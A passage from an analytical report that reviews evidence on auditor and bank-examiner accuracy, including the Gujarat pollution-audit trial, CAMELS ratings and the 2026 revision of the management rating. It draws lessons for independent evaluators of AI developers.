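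The trial also shows that the auditors' honesty depended on their terms of work. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the change. In banking, too, some OTS examiners seem to have become stricter after they moved to the OCC.

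About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants, leaving out plants that were also receiving the extra inspections. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. This difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the other group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only just distinguishable from chance.

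The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants seem to have made nearly all the reductions. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. This pattern fits the deterrence formula, and honest audits might have changed nothing without a regulator to act on them.

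The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who picks and pays the auditor. They argue that each part depends on the others. If auditors don't expect anyone to repeat their measurements, a plant can still bribe the one it is assigned. If plants can choose their auditors, those known for leniency still win customers, even when someone checks their work. The readings that assigned auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, although this evidence rests on timing rather than random assignment.

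Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. They also warn that the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors if the scheme ran longer than two years.

Some of this would work differently for more complex audits. The researchers suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better if an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client works. In a market with few auditors, each has more reputation to protect, which might keep it honest even when the client hires it, as AI developers hire their evaluators. But the researchers doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator, given the recent record of such markets in the United States.

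### Harms that are easy to count

Pollution and workplace injuries are common and fairly cheap to measure. For the final survey in the auditor trial, technicians took 2,953 samples from 408 plants. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, so people could agree on what counted as a violation.

Rare disasters are much harder to study in this way. Let *p*₁ be the yearly chance of a disaster at a company without inspectors and *p*₂ the chance at a company with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

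*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

company-years in each group. If inspectors cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%, *n* is about 4,700. With ten AI developers split into two equal groups, the trial would take more than 900 years.

Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but fewer small incidents don't guarantee a lower chance of disaster. A factory can prevent many cuts and sprains without becoming any less likely to explode. It would be easier to test whether evaluators report accurately, because researchers wouldn't have to wait for anything to go wrong. A second team could repeat a random sample of the evaluators' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

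## How well examiners' ratings predicted bank failure

Researchers can check bank examiners' judgment without repeating the examinations by comparing the ratings with which banks later failed. If the examiners judged well, the banks they rated badly should have failed more often. A rating is meant to summarize a bank's condition, not to forecast failure, and examiners hope to rescue even a bank rated 5, the worst rating. But a rating that couldn't distinguish failing banks from sound ones would also be a poor summary of their condition.

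The most useful comparison for examiners' ratings is with the predictions outsiders could have made from a bank's published accounts or share price. An examiner who predicts failure no better than outsiders could has gained little forecasting ability from being inside the bank. The same would be true of an embedded evaluator at an AI developer.

### Hits, false alarms and rare failures

Suppose a supervisor flags every bank rated 4 or 5 as likely to fail within a year. The hit rate is the share of failing banks it flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of surviving banks it flagged. Flagging every bank would give a perfect hit rate but also a 100% false-alarm rate, so both rates are needed to judge how well the ratings predict failure.

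A rating can flag most of the banks that fail and very few of those that survive, even though most of its warnings are wrong. In a country with 4,500 banks, of which 9 fail in a year, a rating that flags 90% of the failures and 1.5% of the survivors would flag about 8 banks that fail and 67 that survive.

| | Fail | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 67 | 75 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 4,424 | 4,425 |
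| Total | 9 | 4,491 | 4,500 |

Only 8 of the 75 flagged banks fail, or about 11%. In general, if *p* is the share of all banks that fail, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged banks that fail = *hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

In the example, *p* is 0.2%. If a crisis raised it to 2%, about 55% of the flagged banks would fail, even though the examiners would be no better at telling failing banks from sound ones. Whether 67 false alarms are too many depends on what the supervisor does about them, because visiting a sound bank early does much less harm than closing it. Disasters at AI developers should also be rare, so even a good evaluator's warnings would usually be false alarms.

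The supervisor could also flag only the banks rated 5, or all those rated 3 or worse. Each cut-off gives a different hit rate and false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen failing bank has a worse rating than a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

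The ratings that Correia and colleagues collected for US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023 show how this works.

| Rating | Banks within a year of failure | Surviving banks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 33% |
| 2 | 6% | 57% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | 17% | 2% |
| 5 | 70% | 1% |

A failing bank rated 5 has a worse rating than 99% of survivors and ties with the other 1%. Counting each tie as half, it is correctly ranked in 99.5% of comparisons, while a failing bank rated 2 is correctly ranked in only 61.5%. The average over all failing banks is the AUC, 0.96. The AUC does not depend on how common failures are, so it is convenient for comparing different periods, but it can also be very high even if most banks with poor ratings survive.

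### How quickly a rating goes out of date

In the late 1980s, many US banks went several years without an examination. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, measured how long a rating remained useful. They took the latest ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 and checked which of them failed between April 1988 and March 1990; 244 did.

For comparison, Cole and Gunther built a statistical model like those supervisors use for off-site monitoring. It used seven figures from each bank's published accounts, including its capital, income, overdue loans and foreclosed property, but nothing about the quality of its management. They estimated how these figures were related to failures in 1986–88 and applied the result to the accounts for the end of 1987, so the model used only information that predated the failures it was predicting.

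They then ranked the banks from worst to best by each method and counted how many of the failures were among the worst 10%. To break the many ties in composite ratings, they used the average of the component ratings. A random ranking would have put about 10% of the failures in that group.

| Ratings included | Banks | Failures in the worst 10% by rating | Failures in the worst 10% by model |
|---|---|---|---|
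| Latest quarter | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Latest two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Latest three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Latest four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| Only those from 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings predicted failure slightly better than the model did, but ratings older than about two quarters were clearly worse than the model. Even the model produced many false alarms, since more than 750 of the 988 banks it ranked in the worst 10% of the full sample survived.

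The age of the ratings may not explain the whole decline. Examiners generally visited problem banks about twice a year, so the banks with old ratings were probably those that had looked healthy. Their ratings would have been similar, which makes it hard to rank the banks by rating. But when the model ranked the same banks, 95% of the failures were among the 10% it ranked worst, so the accounts contained signs of trouble that the old ratings did not reflect.

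Fresh ratings beat the model by surprisingly little, given that examiners had seen confidential loan files. Cole and Gunther point out that examiners make banks recognize losses, which then appear in the accounts that the model uses. The model's accuracy is therefore partly due to the examiners' work.

Other research suggests that an old rating still has some value. *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions* (Lopez, 1999), a survey of these studies, describes work by Lopez and Beverly Hirtle covering 1989 to 1995. They found that what examiners had learned privately at a bank's last examination helped to predict its current rating for another 6 to 12 quarters. This is compatible with Cole and Gunther's result, because an old rating may be less accurate than the latest accounts and still improve a forecast that uses both.

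Statistical models go out of date as well. King, Nuxoll and Yeager (2005) found in *Are the Causes of Bank Distress Changing?* that the characteristics of failing banks had changed within ten years. Cole and Gunther say that a model like theirs typically needs 50 to 100 failures to make accurate forecasts, but only 11 US banks failed in 1994. Supervisors have still kept using such models between visits, and the FDIC adopted one, SCOR, as its basic method in late 1998.

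Nobody could build a comparable statistical model for AI developers, because there is no list of past catastrophes to build it from. There are therefore fewer alternatives to on-site judgment at AI developers than at banks. That judgment may also go out of date faster, since a developer's risks can change with each new AI model it trains, which is a reason to keep evaluators on site instead of sending them once a year.

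### What ratings add to accounts and market prices

A test that only asks whether a bank failed within two years treats a failure next month the same as one 23 months away. Hazard models use the timing too. In a common version,

*λ*(*t*) = *λ*₀(*t*) × e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

where *λ*(*t*) is the rate at which banks that have survived until time *t* then fail. The baseline *λ*₀(*t*) is the same for every bank, the *x*s are a bank's current characteristics, such as its rating and its capital, and the *b*s measure how much each one matters. If *x*₁ is the rating and *b*₁ is 0.7, a rating one point worse doubles the failure rate, because e^0.7 is about 2. Researchers can put the rating and the accounts into the same model and see whether the rating still helps.

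Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, used hazard models of this kind and found that ratings helped explain when banks failed. Both the composite rating and specific component ratings were informative. Correia and colleagues report that an earlier study by Wheelock and Wilson, covering US banks from 1984 to 1993, also found that ratings predicted failure. Lopez cites a third study, by Barker and Holdsworth, in which ratings remained useful after the researchers controlled for a wide range of public information.

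Wheelock and Wilson also found that a downgrade raised the probability of failure more at a bank that was already weak. In Correia and colleagues' later figures, which allow for a bank's age, banks rated 2 were no more likely to fail within a year than banks rated 1. The probability was 0.2 percentage points higher for banks rated 3 than for those rated 1, 2 points higher for those rated 4 and 19 points higher for those rated 5. About 89% of all ratings were a 1 or a 2, so for most banks the exact rating was almost no help in predicting failure in the coming year.

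In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) used data from 1989 to 1992 to compare supervisors' assessments of large US bank holding companies with those of the stock and bond markets. Supervisors were generally worse than either market at predicting changes in a company's performance, except when they had recently inspected it. In the 1998 version, the researchers had called supervisors "much less accurate overall" and were less sure about this exception.

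The comparison is a little unfair to supervisors because it concerns banks' performance rather than their failure. Shareholders care about future profits, whereas supervisors and bond rating agencies mainly worry about whether a bank can pay its debts. Supervisors and rating agencies each had some information that would have improved the other's forecasts, but supervisors' assessments had little to do with share prices.

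Market prices also provide evidence that examiners discover things investors don't know. Ratings are secret, but Lopez reports that bad news from examinations gradually reached the markets. In the eight weeks after an examination, share prices reacted to downgrades as if they revealed something new. DeYoung and colleagues estimated the part of each rating that came from private information. That part showed up in bond prices about six months after the examination, and it was more often bad news than good. We would expect this if examiners were finding problems that managers preferred to keep quiet, since managers have an incentive to announce good news themselves.

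### The management rating as a predictor

In *CAMELS Ratings and Their Information Content*, Gaul and Jones (2021) studied ratings from 1984 to 2020, a period that includes the savings and loan crisis and the 2008 crisis. They found that both the management rating and the composite rating significantly predicted banks' later performance and risk. This supports the idea that examiners can learn something about a firm's future by judging how well its leaders run it.

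But even a weak relationship can be statistically significant with 36 years of data. The components of a rating also tend to move together, as the agencies found when they analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 for the proposal in the Federal Register (2026). An examiner who finds many bad loans will probably think less of the managers who made them. The management rating would then predict trouble even if it added no information to the asset quality rating.

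Correia and colleagues found that every component rating worsened as banks approached failure, but that downgrades were most common for capital, asset quality and earnings. This gives little reason to think the management rating is an unusually strong signal in a bank's last years, though it might still be a better early warning. Rossi argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that weak risk governance often precedes serious trouble. Losses from bad management usually take years to appear, so the management rating should be most useful several years before a failure.

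### One year ahead and five years ahead

Ratings do worst at predicting failures several years ahead. Correia and colleagues compared composite ratings with statistical models on a sample containing about 550 failures. The models used data from published accounts, including a bank's income, its reliance on expensive deposits and its loan growth over the previous three years. To avoid the benefit of hindsight, the researchers estimated each model only on data up to a given year and then tested it on later failures. The table shows the AUC at each horizon.

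| When the bank failed | Ratings | Accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 2 to 3 years later | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 4 to 5 years later | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Ratings were slightly better than banks' accounts at predicting failures within a year and clearly worse at predicting later ones. Four or five years ahead, a failing bank had a worse rating than a survivor in about two comparisons out of three. In the five years before failure, 52% of failing banks' ratings were a 1 or a 2, compared with 7% in the final year.

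The ratings predicted failures several years ahead poorly, more likely because examiners paid too little attention to rapid lending growth than because the ratings were out of date. When Correia and colleagues used only ratings from the dates of examinations, they got similar results. The banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, but their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. Four to five years ahead, loan growth alone had an AUC of 0.74, well above that of the ratings. From 2000 to 2007, while lending boomed, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low.

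Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may underestimate risks in good times, as investors do. Supervisors may also be reluctant to restrain a bank that looks healthy, because mistakenly holding back a sound business does economic and political damage, as the 2006 dispute over commercial property loans showed. AI evaluators may face a similar difficulty, since a fast-growing developer that has not yet had a serious accident looks more like a bank in a boom than a bank with failing loans.

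These results are also evidence, though only indirect, in the dispute over the management rating. The agencies' analysis found that management had influenced the composite more than any other component, especially in recent years. If management ratings gave strong early warnings, the composite should therefore have predicted failure better at long horizons. However, the other components could have hidden a useful signal in the management rating.

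The Federal Register notice cites Correia and colleagues to support the claim that current ratings have been more informative about failure than balance sheets alone. The table supports this only for failures within a year. The notice also acknowledges that the proposed changes could make ratings less informative, but describes this as unlikely.

The AUC also understates how much examiners' ratings add to the information in banks' accounts. Suppose a supervisor wants to flag just enough banks to catch a tenth of the failures in the coming year. About 28% of the banks flagged using ratings alone would fail, and about 30% of those flagged using accounts alone. Of those flagged using both, 50% would fail. Combining the two hardly changes the AUC, because it is easy to rank most failing banks as riskier than most survivors. The combination helps with the harder task of identifying which of the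 riskiest banks will fail. This is some of the best evidence that examiners learn things inside a bank that aren't in its accounts.

### When supervisors cause the failures they predict

A bank usually fails because an authority decides to close it. Correia and colleagues found that large deposit withdrawals very rarely preceded these closures, which almost always happened on a Friday. A rating of 5 therefore partly reflects whether supervisors are about to close the bank.

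Some of the link between ratings and bank failure comes from how strict the examiner is. Suppose two banks have identical losses. A strict examiner rates the first 5, and the authorities close it. A lenient examiner rates the second 3, and it stays open. The ratings predicted both outcomes, even though the banks were the same. Something like this happened in the 2008 crisis, when strict supervision led to both worse ratings and more failures.

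A bad rating can also change a bank's prospects before anyone considers closing it. The Federal Register notice cites research by Kupiec and colleagues, who found that banks' lending grew much more slowly after a downgrade, even when they accounted for some other differences between banks. Slower growth might save a reckless bank, but it might also deprive a struggling one of income.

Successful supervision makes ratings look less accurate than they are. If a bank rated 4 raises new capital because its examiners insist, and then survives, researchers count the rating as a false alarm. They can't tell which false alarms were banks that would have failed without supervision, but suppose that 10 of the 67 in the example of 4,500 banks were. Then 18 of the 75 flagged banks would have been in real danger, and the rating would have been right 24% of the time instead of 11%.

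The two problems bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The first is probably worst at short horizons, because a closure often follows soon after a rating of 5. Some of the AUC of 0.96 must come from supervisors acting on their own ratings. At longer horizons, supervisors have more time to save a bank, so the low figures may somewhat understate the ratings' accuracy.

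Still, the failures reflected real losses, not only supervisors' decisions. The deposit insurance fund lost heavily on the failed banks, and it would have lost little if supervisors had been closing sound banks to match their ratings. Banks with heavy losses also tended to fail before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, when runs by depositors were common in bank failures and supervisors' decisions mattered less. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studied US banks from 1863 to 2024. In the period before deposit insurance, models based on published accounts predicted failures within a year with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 in modern times.

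Comparing ratings with accounts does not fully avoid the problem, because examiners influence the accounts too. When Correia and colleagues left out the corrections that banks made after filing, the AUC for failures within a year fell only from 0.933 to 0.929. But banks might have reported much less honestly in their original accounts if they had not expected an examiner to check them. The accuracy of a model that uses only published accounts is therefore a poor guide to how well supervisors could manage without examinations.

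The studies by Berger and colleagues and by Gaul and Jones have the advantage of predicting performance, which is a less circular outcome than failure. But performance depends partly on supervisors too, since examiners affect the profits that a bank reports.

Embedded evaluators at AI developers can't close a company, so a harsh assessment is unlikely to cause the disaster it warns about. A warning that came true would therefore be clearer evidence of foresight than a bank failure after a rating of 5. But a warning that worked would be even harder to recognize. If a developer strengthened its safeguards on an evaluator's advice and no accident followed, the evaluator might have prevented one, or there might never have been any danger.

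## What the management rating measures

Examiners can count a bank's overdue loans, but they have to form an opinion of its managers. The management rating is useful only if they notice something about how the bank is run that doesn't yet show up in its accounts. It adds nothing to the other five components if it only repeats what the loans show, and it adds noise if it depends mainly on who the examiner is.

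### What examiners look at

The rating system that US agencies adopted in 1996 lists what examiners should consider when they rate management. In May 2026 the agencies proposed to shorten the list, according to the Federal Register notice.

| What examiners consider | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Oversight by the board and senior managers | Keep |
| Planning for new risks and new lines of business | Keep |
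| Internal controls, audits and record-keeping | Keep |
| Quality of the information that reaches managers | Keep |
| Compliance with the law | Keep |
| Whether one person or a small group dominates the bank | Keep |
| Self-dealing, conflicts of interest and excessive pay | Keep |
| Depth of management and plans for succession | Drop |
| Response to recommendations from auditors and supervisors | Drop |
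| Willingness to serve the community's banking needs | Drop |
| The bank's overall performance and risk profile | Drop |

Because of the last item, the management rating partly repeats the financial components. Examiners also consider how well managers handle risk when they rate each of the other components, so a bank with a poor plan for raising cash in an emergency can lose marks for both liquidity and management. Some overlap would remain even if the definitions were completely separate, because examiners judge managers partly by the loans they made.

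Even so, the management rating reflects more than a bank's accounts. *Noisy Experts* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of each component rating can be explained by a bank's published figures and local conditions. These explain much of the ratings for assets and earnings, but less of those for management, liquidity and market risk. The unexplained part could reflect the examiner's insight or personal taste, and most of the study tries to tell these apart.

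### Isolating an examiner's personal judgment

Two of the four researchers also worked on the comparison of federal and state examiners, but this study follows individual examiners. It covers 13,020 examinations led by 2,272 people between 1998 and early 2020. All the banks had state charters and a regular rotation of examiners, which excludes the largest banks. Half had assets of less than $184 million.

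The researchers began by predicting each composite rating from the bank's accounts, including its capital, profits and bad loans, and from the average rating in the same state and quarter. An examiner's discretion in one examination is then

*d* = *R* − *R̂*

where *R* is the actual rating and *R̂* the predicted one. High ratings are bad, so a positive *d* means that the examiner was tougher than the accounts implied. If the accounts point to 1.8 and the examiner gives the bank a 2, *d* is 0.2.

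A single *d* is weak evidence about the examiner, because the bank may have a real problem that its accounts don't show. But examiners in the same state rotate among banks, so they see a similar mix. Over many examinations the hidden problems should roughly even out across examiners, so one who consistently rates banks more harshly than their accounts imply is probably tough.

To estimate how such an examiner affects a particular bank, Agarwal and colleagues averaged *d* over the examiner's examinations of other banks. Otherwise, a hidden problem at the bank could make its examiner look tough and also explain what the bank did next. They then checked whether tough examiners had been sent to worse banks. They found no clear relationship between an examiner's toughness and a bank's condition at the time, or the later performance of loans the bank had already made.

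### How much examiners disagree

Examiners' toughness had a standard deviation of about 0.135 rating points, after a correction for the small number of examinations per examiner. That is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.66 for all ratings. But ratings are whole numbers, so a small difference in toughness can move a bank from a 2 to a 3, which brings much closer supervision. In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues, a bank whose accounts warranted a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse because of the examiner, and a 5% chance of getting a 1. In the actual data, 6.7% of banks rated 2 fell to a 3 at the next examination, so the researchers conclude that most changes in ratings could be due to a change of examiner.

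That conclusion rests heavily on the simulation. Lead examiners averaged only six examinations each in the data, which is few for judging how tough any one of them is. An examiner who had been a full point tougher at other banks rated the next bank only 0.19 points worse, so most of the apparent toughness did not carry over.

More direct evidence comes from banks that a state and a federal agency examined at the same time, with separate reports. The agencies disagreed in 28% of these cases, and in 31% on management, according to *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (Repullo, 2025), which discusses a revised version of the study. Disagreement was therefore common, but only slightly more so on management than on ratings in general.

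### Half the weight in the composite

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight examiners gave each component in practice by fitting

*R* = *w*₁*C* + *w*₂*A* + *w*₃*M* + *w*₄*E* + *w*₅*L* + *w*₆*S*

to the ratings, with the weights adding up to 1. Management received 49% of the weight, more than three times as much as asset quality, the next heaviest component. After the 2008 crisis its share rose to 56%.

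The increase in management's weight can change a bank's composite rating. Suppose a bank has a 3 for management and a 2 for every other component. With a weight of 49% on management, the formula gives 2.49, which rounds to 2, and with 56% it gives 2.56, which rounds to 3. Examiners don't calculate the composite this way, but the example shows how much it can depend on their opinion of management.

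Examiners also weighted the components differently, so two who agreed on all six could still give different composite ratings. Management's weight was 37% higher in the toughest quarter of examinations than in the most lenient quarter.

The researchers suspect that meeting managers in person leads examiners to trust their impressions of them too much, as psychologists have found in other settings. The same could happen to an evaluator who works beside an AI developer's staff. But the ratings don't prove that examiners make this mistake, because an examiner may form an overall view of the bank first and then choose a management rating that fits it. The management rating would then only seem to drive the composite rating.

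### What a tough examiner does to a bank

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how banks respond to a rating, using only the part of it that came from the examiner's usual toughness. When a tougher examiner made the rating one point worse, the bank's ratio of capital to risk-adjusted assets was 1.8 percentage points higher a year later, and its loan growth was 9.7 points lower. Its next rating was 0.6 points better. The effects on capital and lending were about as large two and three years later, though less certain.

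Few examiners differ by a whole rating point. The estimates imply that an examiner one standard deviation tougher than average leads to about 0.24 points more capital and 1.3 points less loan growth. These estimates also include the effects of everything else a tough examiner does, such as advising managers, so the rating itself may account for only part of the effect.

These banks became more cautious, and extra capital protects any bank. But the examiners' toughness was unrelated to the banks' actual condition, so some of the lending they cut was probably sound. Their bad loans did not clearly fall within the year, which is unsurprising because most were made before the examiner came. It is therefore unclear whether the tougher treatment prevented losses.

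Banks also seemed to prepare for unpredictable examiners. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks held about 0.4 points more capital, and their loans grew 0.7 points more slowly, in states and periods where ratings had recently differed widely from what banks' accounts would predict. The researchers treat this as a drawback of inconsistent supervision, whereas Repullo points out that uncertainty encourages prudence. This comparison is weaker than the others because nobody rotated examiners between states, and the states may have differed in other ways.

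### Examiners against a formula

If examiners are this inconsistent, a formula might do their job better. Agarwal and colleagues compared examiners with a formula on whether more of a bank's existing loans went bad in the following quarter, an outcome that a bad rating could do little to change. They also tested how well each predicted the bank's next rating.

They compared the examiners' composite ratings with two alternatives. The first was a rating predicted from the accounts alone. The second combined the examiners' six component ratings using the same weights for every bank, and they chose those weights to fit the following year's ratings.

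| Component | Examiners' average weight | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12% | 12% |
| Asset quality | 15% | 20% |
| Management | 49% | 29% |
| Earnings | 11% | 13% |
| Liquidity and market risk together | 13% | 26% |

Examiners predicted bad loans better than the formula based on the accounts did. When they had rated a bank more harshly than its accounts implied, more of its existing loans went bad in the next quarter. They had evidently learned something from the loan files and interviews that the formula couldn't use.

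But examiners whose ratings differed most from what the accounts suggested forecast no better than those whose ratings followed the accounts closely. Composites calculated with fixed weights also predicted changes in bad loans slightly better than the examiners' own composites did. This makes sense if most of what examiners learn goes into the component ratings, because fixing the weights keeps that information and removes only the disagreement about how to combine the ratings.

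Fixed weights had a small advantage, and the examiners' composites predicted the next rating better. That test favours the composites, though, because the next examiner has seen the last rating and may be reluctant to give a different one. Repullo thinks the researchers should also soften their claim that extra discretion only adds noise, because the difference between high-discretion and other examiners was only marginally significant. In his view, nobody can cleanly separate useful private information from noise, because that information is itself an imperfect signal of a bank's health.

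A rule that improves forecasts on average can also suppress a correct warning. Agarwal and colleagues report that before Silicon Valley Bank failed, examiners had given it a 3 for management, a 2 for every other component and a composite of 3. With the fixed weights, the composite would have been 2.29, which rounds to 2.

The formula that examiners beat was deliberately simple. In the original version of the paper, the researchers chose not to test examiners against advanced machine learning because the technology was improving so fast that the result would soon be out of date. The revised version, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), makes that comparison. The machine-learning models beat the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks but did not reproduce supervisors' overall assessments. We can therefore no longer safely defend examiners' judgment as the best way to forecast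 a particular number, such as next quarter's bad loans. Examiners' advantage is in collecting information that isn't in the data and weighing problems that no single number covers.

### How much of a rating is private information

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied the same question using the ratings that the Federal Reserve gives to bank holding companies. They used 25,245 examinations of 2,593 companies between 2005 and 2023. A model based on each company's accounts, market data and previous ratings explained 70 to 80% of the variation in ratings.

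Outsiders could not necessarily have worked out three-quarters of every rating, because the previous ratings are confidential and already contain what earlier examiners discovered in private. The unexplained 20 to 30% is new at each examination and includes the examiner's judgment and mistakes as well as fresh information. An older study, *Supervisory information and the frequency of bank examinations*, found that such information goes out of date significantly faster at troubled banks than at healthy ones.

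Ratings from on-site examinations were slightly further from the model's prediction than ratings from off-site ones. The difference was 0.027 points, about 12% of the average gap between rating and prediction. Nearly all of this difference came from privately held companies. For companies with traded shares, which disclose more and have analysts following them, it hardly mattered whether examiners visited. Ratings from examiners based more than 50 miles away were also closer to the prediction, by 0.033 points, than ratings from examiners based nearer.

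Beyhaghi and colleagues infer that examiners add the most information where outsiders know least, which strengthens the case for on-site work at AI developers. But a rating that departs further from a model's prediction isn't necessarily more accurate. Examiners who visit a bank may learn more about it, or may just form stronger impressions.

The researchers think information explains more because banks still responded to unexpected ratings after the analysis adjusted for each examiner's usual toughness. A rating one point worse than predicted led to 5.9% fewer assets and 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more capital. But a bank has to respond to a bad rating whether or not it deserves one. The results for lenient ratings are also evidence against the researchers' explanation. If examiners had been lenient because they knew something reassuring, those companies should have had fewer bad loans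 later. Instead, their rate of bad loans was 0.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 1.3%. Either the examiners had been too optimistic or their leniency encouraged the companies to take more risk.

The estimated effect on capital is also much smaller than the 1.8 points in the study of rotating examiners. Both studies suggest that a tough rating makes a bank more cautious, but they cover different kinds of company and isolate toughness in different ways, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

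Examiners' standards also changed over time, so a bank could get a better rating without being better run. Relative to the model, examiners were most lenient during the 2008 crisis and strictest in 2014, after Congress tightened the rules. They became more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023.

### The 2026 revision

The agencies are now close to reducing management's role in the ratings. On 4 December 2026 their interagency council, the FFIEC (2026), announced final revisions to CAMELS and recommended that its members adopt them. The revised system keeps the basic structure but concentrates on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. It does not take effect automatically. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026), the OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the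 old system until the OCC adopts a new one.

The May proposal shortened the list of factors, dropped the special consideration for management and generally required "material financial risk" before examiners could give a rating of 3 or worse for weak risk management. They could also give such a rating if a bank had unreliable accounts, had failed to safeguard its assets or had seriously broken the law. Problems in specialist reviews, such as those of computer systems or money-laundering controls, would count only if they affected the bank's finances, posed a material financial risk or involved significant lawbreaking. Examiners who wanted to consider a factor not on the list would have to explain why in writing.

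Some of this fits the research. Dropping the special consideration should move the weights in the direction that forecast slightly better, and dropping overall performance from the list removes double-counting. The material-risk test is harder to defend. It ties the management rating more closely to the bank's finances, although the rating exists mainly to find weaknesses before they cost money. Examiners would also lose a useful clue if they could no longer consider whether managers had acted on earlier criticism.

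The agencies went further and asked the public whether an unsatisfactory management rating should be rare when every other component is satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank had this combination of ratings.

The new test is also vague. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that "material financial risk" is ambiguous. Examiners could disagree about what is material instead of about who is a good manager.

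### The dispute over the rating

Banks object that the management rating is subjective, distorts the composite and counts the same fault twice. BPI, their lobby group, calls it "the runaway M" and argues that one would expect a financially strong bank to be well managed. It suggests a replacement that covers only operational risks and internal controls that could affect the bank's finances. A former OCC lawyer quoted in Alix (2026), *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, has also seen the rating given too much weight. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, thought that the May proposal did too little about double-counting. In their comments on the proposal, banks asked for sharper limits on downgrades and perhaps an end to management ratings, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*.

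The evidence supports much of the complaint about the rating's subjectivity and weight, but not the idea that strong finances reliably indicate good management. Correia and colleagues found that fast-growing banks could look healthy several years before they failed.

Supporters of the rating think examiners need it to act early. An accountant told Alix that the financial components tend to be lagging indicators. Mayra Rodríguez Valladares, a risk consultant, called it "a big mistake to de-emphasize management" and worried that examiners would overlook how banks handle suppliers and succession. A post on Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, also argues for keeping examiners' discretion in assessing management, drawing on the history of US bank supervision.

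Scott (2026), in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management*, takes a position between the two sides, arguing that regulators should keep rating management but work with others to agree on what counts as evidence and how to measure it. This fits the finding that moderate limits on discretion helped slightly, although nobody has tested such a system on banks. Jauquet, Denson and colleagues (2026), in *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated*, report that other commenters wanted a separate rating for technology, or publication of composite ratings after 90 or 180 days. Delayed publication would let outsiders check examiners' judgment against what happened next.

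The Federal Reserve has already revised its separate ratings for the largest banks. Campbell (2026) reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed after the revision, a sharp increase from 2024. Some banks may have improved, but changing the definition can raise the share even if management does not improve.

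### What a governance rating captured and missed

Researchers have mostly tested composite ratings, so they have tested examiners' opinions of management mainly as the heaviest part of a larger judgment. In banking, ratings that relied heavily on those opinions captured

- trouble that had not yet reached the accounts, since banks with unexpectedly bad ratings soon had more bad loans;
- weak management at a bank with satisfactory finances, at least in the case of Silicon Valley Bank;
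- probably some facts about privately held companies that outsiders could not see, though the effect of on-site work was small.

They missed or obscured

- risk that built up in good years, when examiners gave fast-growing banks ratings close to the average;
- differences in quality between banks with similar ratings, because the examiner, the agency and the year also affected the result;
- the size of the danger, since the same 3 for management could mean untidy paperwork or a bank about to fail.

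Bank supervisors can partly make up for the last of these with the other five components, which measure the risks themselves. A governance score for an AI developer comes with no comparable risk measures unless someone also tests the developer's models and safeguards.

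## Cases in which examiners were present and trouble still grew

After an expensive bank failure, government auditors and the bank's supervisors publish accounts of what went wrong. These accounts draw on the examiners' confidential files, so readers can learn whether the examiners missed a danger or saw it and failed to stop it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

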